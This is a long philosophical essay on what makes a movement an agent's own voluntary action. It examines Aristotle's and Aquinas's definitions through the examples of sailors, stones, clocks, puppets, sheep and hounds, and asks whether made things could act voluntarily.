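# What makes a movement an agent's own action, and whether machines can act

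## The classical definition of a voluntary movement

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. A woman's arm may go up because she raises it to wave, or because somebody tickles her in her sleep. The two movements could look alike on film, but only the waving is something she does. A theory of action has to explain what must be inside a thing, and what, if anything, it must know, for a movement to count as its own doing. Philosophers first asked this about people, animals and stones, and now ask it about machines as well.

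Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the question its best-known modern form in 1953, when he asked what remains of my raising my arm if we subtract the arm's going up. On a common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as contested, there must be some further factor, missing from an arm that moves only because it is tickled. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had already proposed a desire or act of will that causes the movement. More recent critics doubt that an action divides into a bodily movement and an added ingredient. The answer also depends on the contrast one has in mind. Fire is active when it burns a log, but a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which fire does not. A person knitting a sweater acts intentionally, which a long tradition treats as a further step beyond what the cat does. An account of what makes the knitting intentional may not explain how the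 cat's activity differs from the fire's.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle called an act voluntary when its moving principle lies in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, adapted this definition in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the part New Advent publishes online as *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*. For him, a voluntary movement proceeds from a principle within the mover together with some knowledge of the end, that is, of what the movement is for. The two definitions come from different arguments and classify some cases differently.

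### Force and ignorance as excuses

Aristotle based his definition on how people praise and blame. He observed that they do so for voluntary acts, while they pardon and sometimes pity involuntary ones, so a lawgiver who fixes honours and punishments needs to distinguish the two. Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, warns against reading too much morality into this, because Aristotle had no expression for moral responsibility and the blame in question may be as ordinary as scolding a slave for breaking a pot. Aristotle looked at which excuses people accept and found two, force and ignorance.

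Aristotle calls an act forced when its origin is outside the person and the person contributes nothing. His examples are a man carried off by the wind and a man whom others have in their power. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, which treats the same subjects, he gives a sharper example, in which A takes hold of B's hand and hits C with it while B resists in both will and desire. B has not struck C, even though B's hand has. In *The Voluntary. Fortitude and Temperance*, the part of his commentary on Aristotle that covers these chapters, Aquinas noted that an outside origin does not by itself make an act forced; the person's own inclination must also take no part in it. A patient who lets a physiotherapist lift her arm is not forced, though she does none of the lifting, because, as Aquinas put it in the *Summa*, somebody who is willing to undergo a thing contributes something.

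Aristotle rejected the excuse that pleasant things force us from outside. He argued that everybody does everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble, so the excuse would make every act forced. Forced acts are also painful, whereas people enjoy giving in to pleasure. And those who blame the pleasant object for their base acts tend to take credit for their noble ones.

Aristotle holds that a wicked man's ignorance of what he ought to do does not excuse him, but that ignorance of the particulars of an act does excuse. The particulars are who is acting, what he is doing, what or whom he is acting on, with what instrument, to what end and in what manner. Only a madman could be ignorant of all of these, and nobody could fail to know who is acting, since that is himself. A person can be mistaken about any of the others. Merope, a queen of Greek legend, took her own son for an enemy. A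 man who only wanted to show how a catapult worked let it go off. Someone may think that a sharp spear has a button on its point, or give a man a draught to save him and kill him with it. In all these cases the person moves his or her own limbs, without being pushed by the wind or by someone stronger, but does not know what the movement amounts to in the circumstances.

An act done because of ignorance is not always involuntary. Aristotle called such an act involuntary only if the agent regrets it on learning the truth, and otherwise "not voluntary". Aquinas's commentary gives the example of a man who takes silver, believing it is tin. He did not take silver voluntarily, because he did not know it was silver, but if he is not sorry when he finds out, one can hardly say that he took it against his will. Aristotle also distinguished acting because of ignorance from acting in ignorance. A man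 who is drunk or in a rage may not know what he is doing, but he acts because of the drink or the anger rather than because of his ignorance.

Aristotle held that an act is involuntary when it comes about through force or ignorance. A voluntary act is therefore one that starts in the agent, who knows the particular circumstances. Acts from anger or appetite are also voluntary. Otherwise, Aristotle argued, no animal or child would ever act voluntarily. He added that a man's passions belong to him no less than his reason does.

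A definition reached in this way depends on a complete list of excuses, and the list seems to miss one kind of case. As Bobzien remarks, a person is the origin and efficient cause of her own digestion. Suppose she also knows that she is digesting. Nothing outside forces her and she is ignorant of nothing that matters, yet nobody would say that she digests voluntarily. The definition in the *Eudemian Ethics* excludes this case by requiring that it be in the agent's power not to do the act. The definition in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* lacks that requirement, but Aristotle says in the same chapter that whatever has its moving principle in a man is in his power to do or not to do, and a few chapters later he argues from what is in our power that virtue and vice are voluntary. In Book V he includes the agent's power in the definition itself, and says that people go through natural processes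 such as growing old knowingly but neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. Digestion is still a counterexample to the claim in Book III unless "principle" means something narrower than a cause inside the body, and Aquinas later gave it a narrower meaning.

### The cargo in the storm

Sailors in a storm throw their goods overboard to save the ship. A tyrant holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless the man does something shameful. No outside force moves these people's limbs, and they know what they are doing, but they would all say that they had no choice.

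Aristotle called acts such as throwing cargo overboard in a storm mixed, but nearer to the voluntary. He granted that nobody throws goods away voluntarily in the abstract. But actions are particular, and any sensible man in that storm would choose to lose the cargo, so the words "voluntary" and "involuntary" must be applied to the moment of action. The principle that moves the sailor's arms is also in him, and he could keep the goods and risk the storm.

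Bobzien illustrates the second reason with a modern pair of cases. In the first, a prisoner says "he is in the basement" to escape another beating. The threat works through the fears and desires in his soul, and the words are still his. In the second, someone produces the same sounds by operating his vocal cords directly. That would be force in Aristotle's sense, because the origin is outside the speaker and he contributes nothing.

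Calling the act voluntary does not settle what the man deserves. Aristotle said that people sometimes praise him for enduring something base for a great and noble end, and blame him if he endured it for a trifle. They pardon him if the pressure was more than human nature can stand. But Aristotle thought a man should die rather than do some things, and that the reasons that "forced" Alcmaeon to kill his mother in Euripides' play were absurd. Aquinas added that one may pardon a man who tells a joking lie to escape burning, and he cited Saint Lawrence, who endured roasting on a gridiron rather than sacrifice to idols. Aristotle was more lenient about extreme pressure in the *Eudemian Ethics*. He wrote there that what a man's nature cannot bear does not rest with him, so an act done to avoid violent pain comes closer to being involuntary, whereas in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he spoke only of pardon.

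In the *Summa*, Aquinas refined the verdict on the cargo by distinguishing what a thing is "simply" from what it is "in a certain respect". A thing is simply what it is in actual fact, and in a certain respect what it is only in somebody's thought. The sailor actually throws the cargo away during a storm, and he wills this because it averts something worse. He is reluctant only about throwing cargo away considered apart from the storm, which is not what he is doing. The act is therefore voluntary simply and involuntary in a certain respect. In the English version of Aquinas's commentary, however, such acts are voluntary at the time and involuntary "simply", which there means "in general". Aquinas reaches the same verdict on the sailor in both works, but in the *Summa* he ranks the two descriptions and puts the act as it was actually done first.

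Aquinas considered the objection that the sailor wills the loss only on the condition that it will save the ship, and that what is voluntary only on a condition is involuntary without qualification. He replied that no condition remains when the sailor acts, because the storm is already there. It is the sailor's unwillingness that is conditional, since he would be unwilling if there were no danger. Fear also differs from force, because when stronger men drag somebody away, his will plays no part. The frightened sailor does will the act, for the sake of something else, and wanting a thing for the sake of something else is still wanting it. On this account, a man who hands over his purse at knifepoint does so voluntarily, but for Aristotle and Aquinas "voluntary" does not mean "free" or "blameworthy".

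### The argument of the *Summa*

Aquinas argues for the definition in the first article of question 6, relying on a few terms that he inherited. A principle is that from which a movement starts. It is intrinsic when it lies in the thing that moves, and it need not be a first cause, since Aquinas allowed that outside things may set it going. An end is that for the sake of which a movement happens or someone acts. Appetite is any power of inclining towards something apprehended as good, and its kind depends on how that thing is apprehended. *Thomas Aquinas' concept of freedom* (Simpson 2001) distinguishes an animal's appetite, which responds to what its senses take in and leads to fairly fixed reactions, from the will, or rational appetite, which responds to what the intellect grasps. Because the intellect grasps things in general terms, the will has a fixed inclination only towards the good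 in general, and no particular good determines it.

Aquinas distinguishes two sorts of acts of the will. Wishing is the will's own immediate act, while walking and speaking are acts that the will commands and other powers carry out. Force can stop a man from walking, or drag him where he does not want to go, but it cannot make him wish to go, because a wish is an inclination from within and force comes from outside. According to Hoffmann, Müller and Perkams (2013), in *Aquinas on choice, will, and voluntary action*, Aquinas took the idea of rational appetite from Aristotle and added to it an idea of interior freedom that goes back to Augustine. Aristotle's Greek word for the voluntary, *hekousios*, does not imply such a faculty, and Bobzien finds no separate decision-making power called the Will in his account. The Latin *voluntarium* comes from *voluntas*, "will", so Aquinas had to explain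 why he agreed with Aristotle that animals act voluntarily. His explanation was that animals have a lesser grade of knowledge of the end.

In steps, his argument runs as follows.

1. Some movements have their principle in the thing that moves, and others have it outside. A stone falls from a principle within it and goes up only when something throws it.
2. Whatever acts or moves does so for an end.
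3. So a thing has the complete principle of its movement within it only if it contains a principle of moving for an end, as well as a principle of moving.
4. To do something for an end requires some knowledge of the end.
5. If a thing has an intrinsic principle of movement but no knowledge of the end, then its direction towards the end comes from something else, which has imprinted it. Such a thing does not, properly speaking, move itself.
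6. If a thing has an intrinsic principle and some knowledge of the end, then both the movement and its direction come from within. Such a thing moves itself.
7. "Voluntary" means that movements and acts come from a thing's own inclination.
8. Therefore the movements of things that have an intrinsic principle and some knowledge of the end are voluntary.
9. Human beings know the end of what they do, and move themselves, more than anything else does. So the voluntary is above all in their acts.

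The main idea is in the third step, which says that a movement is fully a thing's own only when both its source and its direction come from that thing. Modern readers will object to the second premise, since physicists no longer suppose that falling stones move towards an end. But the argument depends less on this premise than on the fourth. If the stone's fall has no end, the stone does not act for one, so its fall is still not voluntary. The fourth premise would be rejected by anyone who believes that a thing's internal organisation could direct it towards an end without any knowledge, either in the thing or in whatever made or directed it.

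For a movement to be voluntary, the agent's knowledge has to be part of what starts it. Aquinas identifies the intrinsic principle of a voluntary act with the power of knowing and desiring, and he describes an act of will as an inclination that proceeds from knowledge. A woman who knows that she is digesting her lunch is therefore not digesting it voluntarily. She has an inner principle and may even know what digestion is for, so both conditions can be present, but her stomach would work in the same way if she had never heard of digestion.

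### From the circumstances to the end

Aristotle required knowledge of the particular circumstances, whereas Aquinas requires knowledge of the end, a change he does not point out. In the first article he cites Aristotle, "Gregory of Nyssa" and John of Damascus as authorities for the definition, and reports only that all three require an inner principle and "knowledge", without saying of what. His "Gregory" is Nemesius, a Christian bishop of the late fourth century whose book on human nature circulated under Gregory's name. John of Damascus, or Damascene, was an eighth-century monk. The notes in CCEL's *Concerning what is Voluntary and what is Involuntary*, an English text of his chapter, show that he drew heavily on Nemesius.

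The new wording does not come from Damascene. He still defines a voluntary act as one that originates in an actor who knows each individual circumstance. He lists eight circumstances, much as a teacher of rhetoric would, and the reason for the act is only one of them. The others are the actor, sufferer, deed, instrument, place, time and manner. Aquinas had not misread Aristotle either, since his commentary includes the individual circumstances in the definition.

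In the *Summa* (New Advent's *Question 7. The circumstances of human acts*), Aquinas considers which circumstances of an act matter most. Aristotle had named the circumstances of the action and its end, which Nemesius turned into "what is done" and "why it is done". Aquinas put the "why" first because acts are human in so far as they are voluntary, and the end is what moves the will. If he is right, knowledge of the end is the item on Aristotle's list that makes an act an exercise of will, and an argument about what it is to move oneself can leave the other items for later.

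But the meaning of "end" changes between Aristotle and Aquinas. Aristotle lists the man who gives someone a drink to heal him, and kills him with it, as ignorant of the end. Aquinas explains that such a man knows what he intended but not what followed from his act. The daughters of Pelias, in the *Eudemian Ethics*, are a similar case. They knew that the man was their father, and they killed him while trying to save him. By Aquinas's first article alone, their act is voluntary, since the movement came from them and they had an end in view. To classify the killing as involuntary, Aquinas has to bring the circumstances back in, as he does in article 8. There, a man who has taken proper care shoots an arrow and kills a passer-by he had no way of knowing about, and his ignorance makes the killing involuntary.

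So Aquinas uses two parts of question 6 to do what Aristotle did with one formula. Knowledge of the end determines whether a thing is the sort that moves itself, and knowledge of the circumstances determines which of the things it brought about it did voluntarily. This suits Aquinas's purpose because Aristotle's list consists of excuses, which only people make, while a test based on knowledge of the end applies to any mover. We can use it to compare a stone, a sheep and a sailor without first asking what any of them deserves.

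### Own, intentional, chosen, to blame

Readers of these texts easily confuse four questions that can have different answers in the same case. Of these, the definition most directly addresses whether a movement is the agent's own. Unlike the man in the wind, the sailor makes his own movement, and so does the man with the catapult, since nobody else was moving his hand.

Whether he fired the catapult intentionally is a separate question. He meant to show how it worked and did not mean to shoot. Since Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), philosophers have said that an act can be intentional under one description but not under another. In Donald Davidson's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action, which is intentional when described as flipping the switch or lighting the room,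 but not when described as warning the burglar. Aristotle had no separate word for "intentional". Bobzien notes that translators render his word *hekousios* as "intentional" as well as "voluntary", "willing" and "witting", which can make it harder to distinguish voluntary from intentional action.

An act can be one's own, and even intentional, without being chosen. For Aristotle, choice is a deliberate desire for things in our power, so children and animals, who do not deliberate, act voluntarily but do not choose. What adults do on the spur of the moment is also voluntary but not chosen. Damascene gives the example of a friend who turns up unexpectedly. Our part in the meeting is voluntary, because it pleases us, but we never deliberated about it. Aristotle's word "voluntary" should also not be taken to imply free will in the sense of a choice that nothing determines. Things in our power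 are things we can do or not do, but Bobzien argues that this is compatible with the agent and the circumstances together being enough to bring the act about. Simpson reads Aquinas as holding that animals act voluntarily but only human beings act freely, and that a free act always includes the possibility of choosing otherwise. The philosopher Eleonore Stump has argued against that last point.

Blame does not match any of the other three exactly. The sailor threw the cargo away himself, on purpose and after thinking about it, but he is not blamed, because any sensible man would have done the same. The drunkard is blamed even though he does not know what he is doing. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders because they could have avoided getting drunk. Damascene contrasts a drunken murderer, whose act was not involuntary, with a man who was shooting at the usual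 range and killed his own father, who happened to be passing. A person can even be blamed without moving. Aquinas wrote that if a helmsman stops steering and the ship sinks, people attribute the sinking to him, but only if he was able to steer and it was his job to do so.

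## Stones, arrows and clocks, which move towards ends they do not know

Aquinas begins his account of voluntary movement in question 6 (New Advent translation) with the example of a stone thrown into the air. The thrower starts the movement and gives it its direction. The stone has no tendency to go up, and it falls again once the force of the throw runs out. Aquinas calls such a movement violent, meaning that it comes from outside the thing and goes against its own inclination.

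An outside push is not enough to make a movement violent. Aristotle wrote in *On the Heavens* that the force of a downward throw merely speeds up a stone's natural movement, whereas in an upward throw the force alone causes the movement. He thought that air was the instrument of the force in both throws.

When a stone falls without a push, the movement starts in the stone, but its direction still comes from something else. Aquinas calls the tendency to fall a natural appetite, an inclination that comes from within the stone but involves no knowledge. In his view, the direction ultimately comes from God, who directs all of non-rational nature as a user directs an instrument.

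Aquinas gives even a stone an end. In question 1 of the same part of the *Summa*, *Man's Ultimate End*, he argues that every agent must be fixed on some definite effect, since otherwise it would not do one thing rather than another. Human beings are fixed on an effect by their will, and stones by natural appetite. The argument shows that something must explain why stones go down rather than sideways, but not that the explanation must be a purpose. However, Aquinas sometimes uses "end" in a weak sense. In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, he applies the word to whatever a thing's inclination tends towards, whether or not the thing knows it, so the target is the end for both the archer and the movement of the arrow.

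The arrow is Aquinas's standard example of a thing that gets its direction from elsewhere, since the archer both launches and aims it. In *Man's Ultimate End* he says that a man moves himself towards an end, whereas the archer moves the arrow towards one, and he classes everything that lacks reason with the arrow. Like the arrow, a falling stone did not supply its own direction. But a stone remains inclined to fall even when it is lying on a shelf, while an arrow has no inclination of its own to fly at a target.

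A human being can be in the arrow's position too. Aquinas allows that a man who acts at someone else's command need not know the end. A servant who carries a sealed letter across town may not know what his master hopes to achieve by it. He knows he is taking the letter to a certain house, so he has an end of his own in view, but the purpose of the errand is his master's.

In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas answers an objection about a hound that seems to reason as it tracks a stag. He replies that a mover's power shows in the things it moves. An arrow flies straight at its target as though it had reason to direct it, and clocks and all other machines people build appear to have reason too. He says that natural things are related to divine art as artificial things are to human art. Orderly behaviour is therefore evidence of reason, but the reason may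 belong to the maker rather than the thing.

Aquinas does not discuss how clocks work. In a clock with a falling weight, the movement starts inside the case, because the weight goes down by its own inclination. But the weight has no inclination to mark the hours. The clock marks them because its maker arranged the wheels to turn at the right rate as the weight falls. Aquinas also does not mention that a clock can keep time for years after its maker dies, whereas an archer has to aim every shot. On his account, the clock's direction towards its end still comes from the clockmaker, because the clock does not know what it is for.

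Aquinas supports his view of the hound by observing that all things that share a nature act in the same way, which he takes as a sign that they do not choose. Clocks of one design would also act alike. But variety does not prove choice, since two clocks from the same workshop may come to show different times as they wear, without either having chosen to.

### Does a falling stone move itself?

In question 6, Aquinas says that the principle of a stone's fall is in the stone. This appears to contradict New Advent's *Question 18. The life of God*, from an earlier part of the *Summa*, where he writes that an external force moves heavy and light bodies. That force is either whatever generated them and gave them their form, or whatever removed an obstacle from their way.

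In Question 18, Aquinas defines living things as those that move themselves. An objector argues that all natural bodies seem to have a principle of movement in them, so stones should count as living. Aquinas answers that a stone moves only when it is out of its proper place and rests once it gets there, whereas a plant's vital movements belong to its natural condition. He adds that people call running water "living" only because it looks as if it moves itself.

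His answer comes from Book VIII of the *Physics*, where Aristotle thought the falling stone and the rising flame were the hardest cases. We can see who lifts a stone, but nothing seems to be moving it when it falls. Aristotle gave four reasons for denying that the falling stone moves itself.

1. Moving oneself is peculiar to living things.
2. A thing that can make itself walk can also make itself stop, but a stone cannot stop halfway down.
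3. It would be unreasonable for a thing that moves itself to have only one kind of movement. If it were up to fire to rise, it would also be up to fire to sink.
4. Whatever moves itself must have one part that acts and another that it acts on. A stone is continuous, so no part of it can act on the rest.

In his commentary on the *Physics*, Aquinas treated some of these arguments as weaker than others. He took the arguments about stopping and about having only one kind of movement to be only probable, because they rest on the self-movers we see around us. Aristotle wrote "unreasonable", not "impossible", and he later argued that a self-mover with a completely unmoving mover inside it would move always and in one way. The ability to stop is therefore good evidence that an animal moves itself, but a thing could move itself without being able to stop.

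If the stone does not move itself, something else must move it. Aristotle found the mover by distinguishing two senses of "potentially". A student who has yet to learn a science potentially knows it, and so does a scholar who has learned it but is not thinking about it. The student needs a teacher, while the scholar will use the knowledge at once unless something prevents it. In Aristotle's physics water can turn into air, and until it does it is potentially light in the way that the student potentially knows. Air trapped under water is like the scholar, because it is already light. To be light is to tend upwards, so the air rises as soon as the obstacle is gone. Heavy things tend downwards in the same way.

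For Aristotle, the real cause of a fall is whatever made the thing heavy, so someone who pulls a pillar from under a roof moves the roof only incidentally. He compares this to a ball bouncing off a wall, where the thrower, not the wall, is the real cause of the movement. Aquinas said that asking why a heavy thing moves downwards is the same as asking why it is heavy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Natural Philosophy* describes an element's movement to its natural place as the last stage, sometimes delayed, of the process that generated the element.

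Aristotle concluded that a heavy body has within it a source of undergoing movement, but not of causing it. In his commentary, Aquinas calls this a passive principle and holds that it is enough to make a movement natural. He rejects the view that matter must also contain an active principle. This removes the contradiction between Aquinas's two statements about the stone. The principle inside the stone in question 6 is passive, and the extrinsic force in question 18 is the active cause that made the stone heavy or released it. Even in question 6, Aquinas says that things without knowledge of the end do not move themselves.

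Aquinas needs to distinguish an inclination from a mere capacity. People can throw stones into the air, so a stone has a capacity to undergo upward movement, and if any such capacity counted as an intrinsic passive principle, the thrown stone would have one for its upward movement too. *Treatise on Action*, a set of notes on this part of the *Summa*, gives the example of water, which Aristotelians thought was naturally cold, though fire could heat it. Similarly, a stone rises only if something throws it, but falls whenever nothing holds it up.

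### Puppets and a toy wagon

Animals and machines, unlike stones, have parts that push and pull one another. In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle compares animal movement to that of automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases the levers and sets the twisted strings going. He likens an animal's bones to the wooden levers and its tendons to the strings. He also mentions a toy wagon that the child riding it pushes straight ahead, but that goes in a circle because its wheels are of unequal size.

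Aristotle wanted to explain how the soul moves the body, and how a small change near the heart can have large effects elsewhere, as a slight shift of the rudder swings a ship's prow a long way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), the puppets illustrate a natural chain of events that runs quickly because the body is suited to it. An animal's body heats up when it perceives something pleasant and cools when it perceives something painful. The heat or cold makes a gas near the heart expand or contract, which supplies the force that works the tendons and joints. The animal is unaware of these inner events.

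Aristotle saw one difference between the animal and the toys, which is that nothing in the puppets or the wagon changes in quality. (He added that the wagon would still go round in a circle if its inner wheels grew and shrank by turns.) In an animal, the same part can swell with warmth, shrink with cold and change its form. Sensations, imaginings and ideas cause these changes. Imagining something frightening has much the same effect as meeting it, which is why people shudder at a mere idea.

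An animal must differ from a puppet in more than the swelling and shrinking of its parts. A craftsman could build a puppet with a metal rod that lengthens in the sun. The puppet would then have a part that changed in quality, but it would not feel the heat or want to get into the shade. An animal's movement begins when it perceives something as pleasant or painful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about desire, which for Aristotle is a heating or chilling of the body but also involves perceiving the thing desired. In the entry's account, the act of perceiving moves the body without itself being in motion. An animal therefore has a mover distinct from what is moved, which Aristotle could not find in a stone.

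Galluzzo (2024) asks in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots* whether automata threaten Aristotle's sharp distinction between artificial and living things. The passage about the puppets suggests that complicated machinery alone would not threaten it, since Aristotle saw levers and strings in animals too. A machine that moved because of what it perceived would be a more serious challenge.

### If something else put the principle there

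Even an animal that perceives and desires did not give itself those powers. Everything inside an agent seems to have come from outside it, whether from its parents, its surroundings or, as Aquinas believed, God. One could conclude that a human being differs from an arrow only in being much more complicated.

Aquinas raises this objection in three forms at the beginning of question 6. The thing a man wants is outside him, and it moves his appetite. Aristotle also argued that no new movement arises in an animal unless some movement outside it came first. In John's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that without him they can do nothing, which seems to mean that nobody acts of himself.

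Aquinas answers the point about the things we want by saying that a principle need not be a first principle. A thing may come first among causes of one kind and still depend on a cause of another kind. In his example, from medieval astronomy, a heavenly body is the first source of alteration in things below it, although a higher mover carries that body round. Similarly, the power of knowing and desiring comes first among the sources of appetitive movement, even though other kinds of cause act on it.

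Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that outside movements come first, and describes two ways they affect an animal. In the first, a lion sees a stag approaching and begins to move towards it. In the second, cold or heat changes the animal's body, and the change rouses a desire. In both cases the outside cause acts through the animal's own appetite. The lion therefore differs from a man carried off by the wind, because the wind would carry him just as far if he wanted nothing.

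In his reply about God, Aquinas says that God moves the will itself, as well as putting attractive things in front of people and altering their bodies. An act of will can still be voluntary, just as a stone's fall is natural even though God is its first mover, because each has the inner principle that voluntary and natural movements require. God also does not force the will, since nothing can force a wish. *Treatise on Action* explains that God gives the will its first inclination, towards human flourishing, much as whatever generates a body gives it its tendency to fall. Neither movement is violent, because each agrees with the nature of the thing. Aquinas accepts that people do not choose this last end. In question 18, as New Advent translates it, nature supplies the last end and the intellect cannot help willing it.

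This reply seems to undermine what Aquinas said about the stone. He denied that the stone moves itself because something else had imprinted its direction. But if God gave human beings their last end, something else imprinted their direction too. To distinguish the two cases, Aquinas has to rely on knowledge rather than on the source of the direction. A stone does not know where it is going, so nothing in it directs its movement. A man did not give himself the desire for happiness, but he knows what he is seeking, and that knowledge is part of what moves him.

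Some philosophers would object that a man is not the real source of an act if God, or a chain of causes from before his birth, made him will it. The replies in question 6 show only that an act can have outside causes and still come from within, which does not answer this objection about free will. Aquinas defends freedom separately in question 13 (New Advent's text), where he explains that no particular good determines the will because reason can find something lacking in each.

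The replies also apply to made things, because Aquinas compared God's relation to nature with a craftsman's relation to a clock. If having a maker ruled out voluntary movement, then on his view no sheep or human being could move voluntarily. Being designed therefore does not rule it out, and neither does having goals set by someone else, though modern critics often raise this against machines. Voluntary movement requires knowledge of the end. A clock's movement is not voluntary because nothing in the clock apprehends the hour, and this would be equally true of a clock that had formed by chance.

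In these passages, Aquinas never considers a made thing that knows its end, and his physics suggests another obstacle to its moving voluntarily. In his commentary on the *Physics*, he remarks that a bench can burn because it is wood, not because it is a bench. If the inclinations of made things belong only to their materials, then the weight in a clock falls because it is heavy, and the clock, as a clock, is not inclined to do anything. To move voluntarily, a made thing would need an inclination that belonged to it as a whole, and some knowledge of what that inclination was towards.

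## A sheep and a hound, which perceive an end without reasoning about it

Unlike a clock, a sheep that runs from a wolf has an inclination to run that belongs to the whole animal, and it runs because it has seen the wolf and taken it for something to get away from. Aquinas therefore counts the running as voluntary, although he does not think the sheep has considered what to do. In question 6 of the *Summa* (New Advent translation), he allows for such cases by distinguishing two grades of knowledge of an end.

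An agent has perfect knowledge of an end when it apprehends the thing that is the end, knows it as an end, and knows how the means are related to it. Imperfect knowledge consists only in apprehending the thing. A woman walking to a well knows that water is her goal and that walking there is a way to get it, so she can ask whether the stream is nearer or whether she is thirsty enough to go. A thirsty sheep perceives the water and goes to it at once. Aquinas calls the woman's walk perfectly voluntary and the sheep's imperfectly voluntary.

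He says that animals have imperfect knowledge through their senses and their "natural estimative power", which he explains in the First Part of the *Summa* as the power to perceive a thing as harmful or useful without reasoning about it. A sheep sees a wolf's colour and shape, but it flees because it perceives the wolf as an enemy, not because it dislikes the colour. In the same way, a bird gathers straw because it is useful for its nest, not because it looks or feels pleasant.

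Aquinas held that animals do not know the reasons for their own judgements. On that view, the bird perceives the straw as something to pick up, without knowing that it is worth picking up because it is useful for a nest. That usefulness explains why birds have this response, which Aquinas traced to God. The bird seems to be a problem for the definition only if it takes the straw as useful for a nest, because it would then apparently grasp how a means is related to an end, which Aquinas reserves for rational creatures.

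Animals have no will, but Aquinas held that the word "voluntary" can be extended to creatures with a likeness of one. He had given a simpler account some years before in the *Disputed Questions on Truth*, in the article titled *Whether there is free choice in beasts* on Aquinas.cc. There he says that Aristotle called animals' acts voluntary in the sense in which the voluntary is opposed to the violent. (The Latin is *opponitur violento*, which the English version beside it mistranslates as "opposed to the will".) By this contrast alone, the falling stone's motion would also count as voluntary, but the *Summa* excludes it by requiring knowledge.

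### Three grades of self-movement

In question 18 of the First Part, Aquinas ranks living things by how much of their movement comes from themselves. He considers whether they carry out the movement, acquire the form that prompts it, and propose its end. A "form" here is whatever in the mover makes it move one way rather than another.

Plants only carry out their movements. An oak grows and decays by itself, but its nature determines how it grows and what the growth is for. Animals also acquire, through their senses, the form that prompts them to move. A sheep runs downhill on a particular morning because it has seen a wolf at the top, not because its nature fixed that movement in advance. Aquinas thought that the better an animal's senses are, the better it moves itself. Shellfish, which he believed had only touch, merely open and close, and so hardly rank above plants. Animals that can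 perceive things at a distance can travel towards them.

No animal, however, sets its own ends. Its ends come from nature, and instinct moves it towards them when it perceives something relevant. Human beings can set their own ends because they understand how ends and means are related. In a person, the intellect directs the powers of sense and desire, which in turn move the limbs. Aquinas compares this to the way one craft directs another. A navigator decides what kind of ship is needed, a ship designer decides what the ship requires, and a humbler craftsman prepares the timber.

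Even people do not propose their last end, happiness, to themselves. In question 13 (New Advent has the text), Aquinas adds that an end in one activity may be a means in another. A physician, as a physician, does not choose whether to aim at health. But someone responsible for a person's soul may have to choose between health and sickness, because bodily health is for the good of the soul. Aquinas cites Saint Paul, who wrote that he was strong when he was weak. One can keep asking what each end is for until one reaches happiness.

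The end that nature gave a man is less specific than the ends it gave a sheep. When a sheep meets a wolf, its inclination to safety leads to one kind of movement. A man desires to be happy, but he has to work out for himself what would satisfy that desire, for example whether to become a shepherd or a monk.

### Why the sheep must run

Aquinas argued that a sheep does not choose between grasses, even though it eats one and refuses another. Its appetite is already inclined to one of them, and it goes to that grass as soon as it perceives it, much as fire goes up rather than down without choosing to. Choice requires an appetite that can go to more than one thing.

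In the *Disputed Questions*, Aquinas explained this difference by the way each creature knows things. His argument has four steps.

1. Movement follows desire, unless something prevents it.
2. Desire follows the creature's judgement about the particular thing to be done now.
3. So if the judgement is not in the creature's power, neither the desire nor the movement is.
4. A judgement is in a creature's power only if the creature can judge that judgement in turn, and only reason can do this, because only reason reflects on its own acts.

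He concluded that the root of all freedom lies in reason.

The second step seems false, because people often want what they believe to be bad. Aquinas gives the example of a man who knows that fornication is wrong and wants to commit it anyway. Aquinas answered that the man's desire conflicts only with his general judgement. The man also judges that this particular act would be good for him now, and his desire follows that judgement.

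Aquinas thought that animals make judgements. A sheep judges that it should flee a wolf, though it does so by natural instinct and without comparing alternatives. He even granted animals a sort of conditional freedom, since a sheep can run or stay where it is, depending on how it judges. But the sight of the wolf determines that judgement, so the sheep must be afraid and flee. In the same way, an angry dog must bark and attack. A shepherd who sees the wolf may be just as frightened as the sheep, but he can ask whether his fear is a good guide. He may notice that the wolf is lame, or think that he owes it to the flock to stay.

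The power to judge his own judgement may not make the shepherd free. If his upbringing and the state of his nerves determine his second judgement, he was always going to act as he did and only took longer than the sheep. To answer this worry, Aquinas has to rely on his separate claim that no particular good compels the will. But the power makes a difference even if everything has a cause. A shepherd who notices that the "wolf" is his neighbour's dog, or that he has a duty to stay, can correct his first judgement because he sees what was wrong with it. On Aquinas's account, a sheep drops its first judgement only when something else it perceives prompts a new one.

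Aquinas knew that animals learn. He considered the objection that people guide animals with rewards and threats, just as they guide one another. He agreed that people do this, and said that the memory of past favours or blows makes an animal perceive a thing as a friend or an enemy. A dog beaten by its trainer obeys his signals out of fear. Training changes how a thing appears to the dog, but Aquinas thought the dog still responds to that appearance in the only way it can.

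### Whether animals of one kind act alike

A hound following a stag reaches a place where the road divides into three. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The hound seems to have reasoned that the stag must have taken the third road because it did not take the other two. The story is ancient, and later writers credited it to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. Aquinas accepted that hounds behave like this but credited the reasoning to their maker, just as the reasoning behind a clock belongs to the clockmaker. His evidence was that animals of the same nature always act alike.

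Aquinas's claim that animals of the same kind act alike is too strong as an observation, as his own remarks about training show. Two dogs from one litter will behave differently towards a man who has fed one and beaten the other. He must mean that animals of the same kind act alike if they have had the same experiences and are in the same situation. That claim is harder to refute but also much harder to check, and a determinist would make the same claim about people.

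Even perfect uniformity would be weak evidence against reasoning. Ten accountants who add up the same column should get the same total, and hounds that reasoned by elimination would all take the third road. A better test would use a situation in which a reasoning hound and an unreasoning one would act differently, such as a road that divides into four. After ruling out two roads, a hound reasoning by elimination would still have to sniff at the third, whereas one that had merely formed a habit of running on after two failures would not stop to sniff.

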